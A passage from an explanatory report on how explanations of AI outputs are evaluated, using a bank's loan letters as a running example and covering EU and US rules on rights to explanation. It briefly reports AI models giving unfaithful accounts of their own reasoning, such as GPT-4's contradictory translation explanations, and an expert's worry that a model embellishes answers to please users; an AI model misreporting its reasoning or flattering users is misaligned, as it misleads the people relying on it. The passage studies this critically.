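Each level costs more than the one before and comes closer to what the bank wants to know. Researchers can't skip the expensive levels, because an explanation that does well in an automatic test may still fail with people. Liao and Vaughan describe an experiment in which they and others showed people the inner workings of a simple linear model. This explanation was as faithful as possible, but it made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much to take in. In another study,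 data scientists used two popular explanation tools to look for problems in datasets and models. The study found evidence that the tools could hinder this work by making the data scientists too confident in the model.

Involving people doesn't guarantee a useful test either. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles on user studies, cites an earlier review which found that questionnaires in this field mostly cover transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. A bank employee could rate an explanation highly on all five even if it misled her. The Jyväskylä review, *Explainable Generative AI*, sorts evaluations into five types, including anecdotal evidence, in which researchers present a few examples that look convincing without analysing them thoroughly.

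### When there is no single right answer

Automatic tests work best on labels. If the correct label is "reject", a program only has to check whether the model returned "reject". Liao and Vaughan explain that researchers usually evaluate generated text by comparing it with a reference text, either counting shared words or comparing numerical encodings of the two. The reference is often whatever was available, such as the highlights that a news site printed above an article.

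Counting shared words can go badly wrong with explanations. Suppose the reference is "The length limit left no room for the appeal notice", which has ten words:

- "The length limit left room for the appeal notice" contains nine of the ten words and says the opposite.
- "Three sentences were too few to fit everything in" contains none of them and is correct.

Numerical encodings would help with the second sentence, but one missing "no" may change an encoding very little.

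Even with a better measure of similarity, researchers would need a correct explanation to compare with, and usually nobody has one. Some use reasons that people have written for the same answers instead. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues class this as a test of plausibility, and it can reward unfaithful explanations. For example, Claude would score well by saying that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, because most people would write the same.

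One test that needs no reference checks whether a method gives similar explanations for the same prediction on repeated runs. This is sensible when the prediction is a label. But if a model writes two different letters from one prompt, the letters may have different causes, and a good method should then give different explanations.

Researchers can also compare a model's explanations to find contradictions that a single explanation may not reveal. Liao and Vaughan reproduce a case in which an early version of GPT-4 translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese using the masculine noun for "doctor". When asked why, it replied that masculine is usually the default, but listed "teacher" among the professions where the default is feminine. In a new session, it translated "teacher" with a masculine noun and explained that masculine was the default.

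A contradiction can show that at least one explanation is unfaithful, but finding none doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. According to Liao and Vaughan, common faithfulness tests have this weakness, and researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. They cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who consider it unproductive to keep looking for counterexamples. Any explanation produced after the fact is an approximation, so a determined researcher can probably find a case where it fails. It would be more useful to know how often it fails, and on which kinds of output.

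### Faithfulness, understanding and reliance

Technical researchers usually want an explanation to match the model's computation, because they often use explanations to repair the model. If a developer blames a length limit for an omission in the model's output when the cause is the training data, they will fix the wrong thing.

Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction start from the person who receives the explanation. They usually cite Tim Miller's 2019 review, which found that people explain why one thing happened rather than another, pick one or two causes out of many, and adapt what they say to the listener. If yesterday's letter included the appeal notice and today's doesn't, the employee wants to know what changed. The model's architecture is also a cause of today's letter, but mentioning it wouldn't help her. Social research therefore treats leaving out most of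 the causes as a normal part of explaining, even though the result is incomplete by technical standards.

Liao and Vaughan combine the two views. They want an explanation to be at least reasonably faithful, understandable to its recipient and useful for their goal. They also distinguish finding the reasons from communicating them, and argue that most technical methods only find them. In one of their studies, a system learned which reasons a person would want to hear and presented mainly those. People found these selected explanations easier to process and became better at detecting the model's errors.

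Much of this research aims for appropriate trust, which means trusting a system as much as it deserves. By this standard, an explanation can succeed by lowering its reader's trust. Appropriate trust is harder to define for a language model than for a classifier, because someone can trust the model, just one of its functions, the application built on it, or the company that sells it. The bank employee may be right to rely on the model's grammar but not on its figures, and a single questionnaire item about trust would not distinguish between them.

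### Explanatory AI and the problem of persuasion

Meske and colleagues, who work partly in information systems, propose "Explanatory AI", a way of designing systems that use generative models to help people understand a recommendation well enough to act on it. They say XAI mainly explains how a model arrived at an output, while Explanatory AI explains why the output makes sense in the user's situation.

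Meske and colleagues give the example of a loan decision that is explained with a feature-importance report to the people who check that the lender follows the rules, and in ordinary language to the applicant. An Explanatory AI system could also be used where there is no decision to explain, for instance to teach a trainee nurse how to apply a bandage. Meske and colleagues accept that human-centred XAI already does some of this, and describe their proposal as a shift of emphasis that complements XAI.

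One objection is that this approach rewards persuasion. A system designed to make recommendations seem sensible could do so for bad ones too, and generative models are very good at sounding sensible. In the experiments with the fictional model Theta and with loan applications, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Meske and colleagues themselves cite a 2026 study by Papenkordt and colleagues in which numbers, such as a measure of certainty, could help people notice errors, but verbal explanations made them rely on the AI more, and giving them both increased blind trust. One of the six AI experts Meske and colleagues interviewed also worried that a model would embellish its answers to please the user.

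Their reply is that sounding sensible is only one of five things to check:

- **Plausibility:** does the explanation make sense to the user?
- **Fidelity:** does it match the evidence it claims to represent, such as the factors that decided a credit score?
- **Truthfulness:** are its facts correct?
- **Domain validity:** does it agree with accepted professional knowledge?
- **Actionability:** does it help the user make a responsible decision?

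They also give a rule for simplifying. An explanation may leave things out if what remains is true of the system, but it must not add a reason that the evidence doesn't support. If debt decided an application and a missed payment made a small difference, the bank could tell the applicant only about the debt. It couldn't add that they had moved house too often if the classifier never used their address. The higher the stakes, the less an explanation may leave out and the more strictly someone has to check it.

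This answers the objection in principle, because a fluent but invented explanation would fail on fidelity. In practice, measuring fidelity requires the technical tests that the approach was meant to make secondary. This is manageable for a credit classifier, since a program can calculate which factors mattered. It is much harder when a language model both writes a letter and explains its wording, because nobody has established the true causes to compare the explanation with. Meske and colleagues define fidelity by reference to the decision model or the source documents and exclude the computation of the model that writes the explanation. That works when the two models are separate, but it leaves unsolved the case of a model that explains its own letter.

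An explanation could also meet all five criteria and still mislead, because readers draw conclusions it doesn't support, as Xuan and colleagues found with charts. The proposal hasn't been tested in an experiment. Its ten design principles are illustrated only with mock-ups, and the AI experts came from the researchers' professional network.

### Four verdicts on one explanation

The model's explanation was that the three-sentence limit left no room for the appeal notice. Suppose the bank generates 100 letters with the limit and 100 without it, and the notice is missing from 95 of the first set and 90 of the second. A difference of five letters could easily be due to chance. Suppose also that the main cause is the 5,000 old letters the software firm used for fine-tuning, which rarely mentioned appeals, and that the bank's policy requires the notice in every letter, however short.

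| Who judges the explanation | What they want to know | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | Does the notice come back without the limit? | Poor, since 90% of letters still leave it out |
| Researcher in human-computer interaction | Does the employee understand the explanation and act well on it? | Good for this letter, because she adds the notice by hand |
| Designer of Explanatory AI | Does it meet all five criteria? | Plausible, but it fails on fidelity, and a length limit is no excuse under the bank's policy |
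| Applicant's lawyer | Does it give the reasons for refusing the loan? | Irrelevant, because it concerns only the wording of the letter |

The second verdict depends on how many letters the researcher observes. After one letter, the explanation looks helpful, although any remark about the missing notice would have prompted the employee to add it. If she then removes the limit, thinks she has solved the problem and stops checking, about 90 of her next 100 letters will go out without the notice. She needs a faithful explanation as soon as she uses it to predict what the model will do next, even though she has no other interest in the model's computation.

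The technical researcher's preferred explanation might not help her either. A list of influence scores for 5,000 old letters could point to the real cause and still leave her with no idea what to do. The most useful explanation for her would be a sentence saying that the model learned from letters without appeal notices, so she should check every letter until the software firm fixes it. Writing that sentence takes technical research to find the cause and social research to work out what she needs to be told.

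### Rights to an explanation

For a lawyer, an explanation has to let someone exercise a right. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into a result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

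The ruling requires both qualities that researchers argue about. "Actually used" means the explanation must be faithful, and "intelligible" means people must be able to understand it. The ruling would therefore exclude a friendly story about the customer's finances, which would not be faithful, and a printout of the model, which people would not understand.

That right concerns decisions made by automated means. *Article 86* of the EU AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions made by people who use an AI system's output. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's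 role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

It is hard to say when this right takes effect. Under *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026. But in July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules on classifying these systems, and on what their providers and users must do, now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus didn't postpone. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that every deadline has moved.

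The right has formally existed since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply yet. The wording leaves room for two arguments. A rejected applicant could argue that credit assessment is on the high-risk list and that this is enough. The bank could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk before December 2027.

The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps its present credit classifier unchanged might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR.

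American bank regulators have left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their previous guidance in April 2026. In its bulletin of 17 April, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and states that such models "are not within the scope of this guidance". According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies promised to request information soon about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

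American regulators give large banks guidance on validating conventional credit models, but this guidance doesn't cover the language model that summarises an applicant's file. Other laws still apply, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. But a bank can't give accurate reasons if a faulty summary influenced its decision and nobody checked the summary.

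### When the output is advice or a draft

Rights to explanation are written for decisions, but generative models often produce something else. If a credit classifier rejects an applicant and a language model only writes the rejection letter, Article 86 should eventually let the applicant ask about the rejection. It wouldn't oblige the bank to explain why the letter includes an apology or leaves out the right to appeal, even though the applicant could miss the chance to appeal because of that omission.

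Suppose the language model summarises the application and an employee decides. The decision rests partly on the summary, so Article 86 might apply, but only if the summariser counts as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, unless they profile people. A bank could argue that its summariser only does preparatory work. The applicant could reply that summarising a person's finances to help a bank judge that person is profiling.

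Advice to the applicant fits the law's model of a decision even less well. If the bank's chatbot tells someone to wait six months before applying again, and they wait needlessly, the bank hasn't made a decision about them. The applicant chose to wait, based on advice that may have come from another lender's old letters. Article 86 gives them no right to find out where that advice came from.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply when a language model drafts recommendations that employees almost always sign.

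It would then matter how much the employees rely on the draft. The bank can't tell from their signatures, because an employee who signs a draft might have reached the same conclusion alone. It could borrow a step from He and colleagues' loan experiment and ask employees to decide on a sample of applications before they open the model's draft, then count how often they change their minds.
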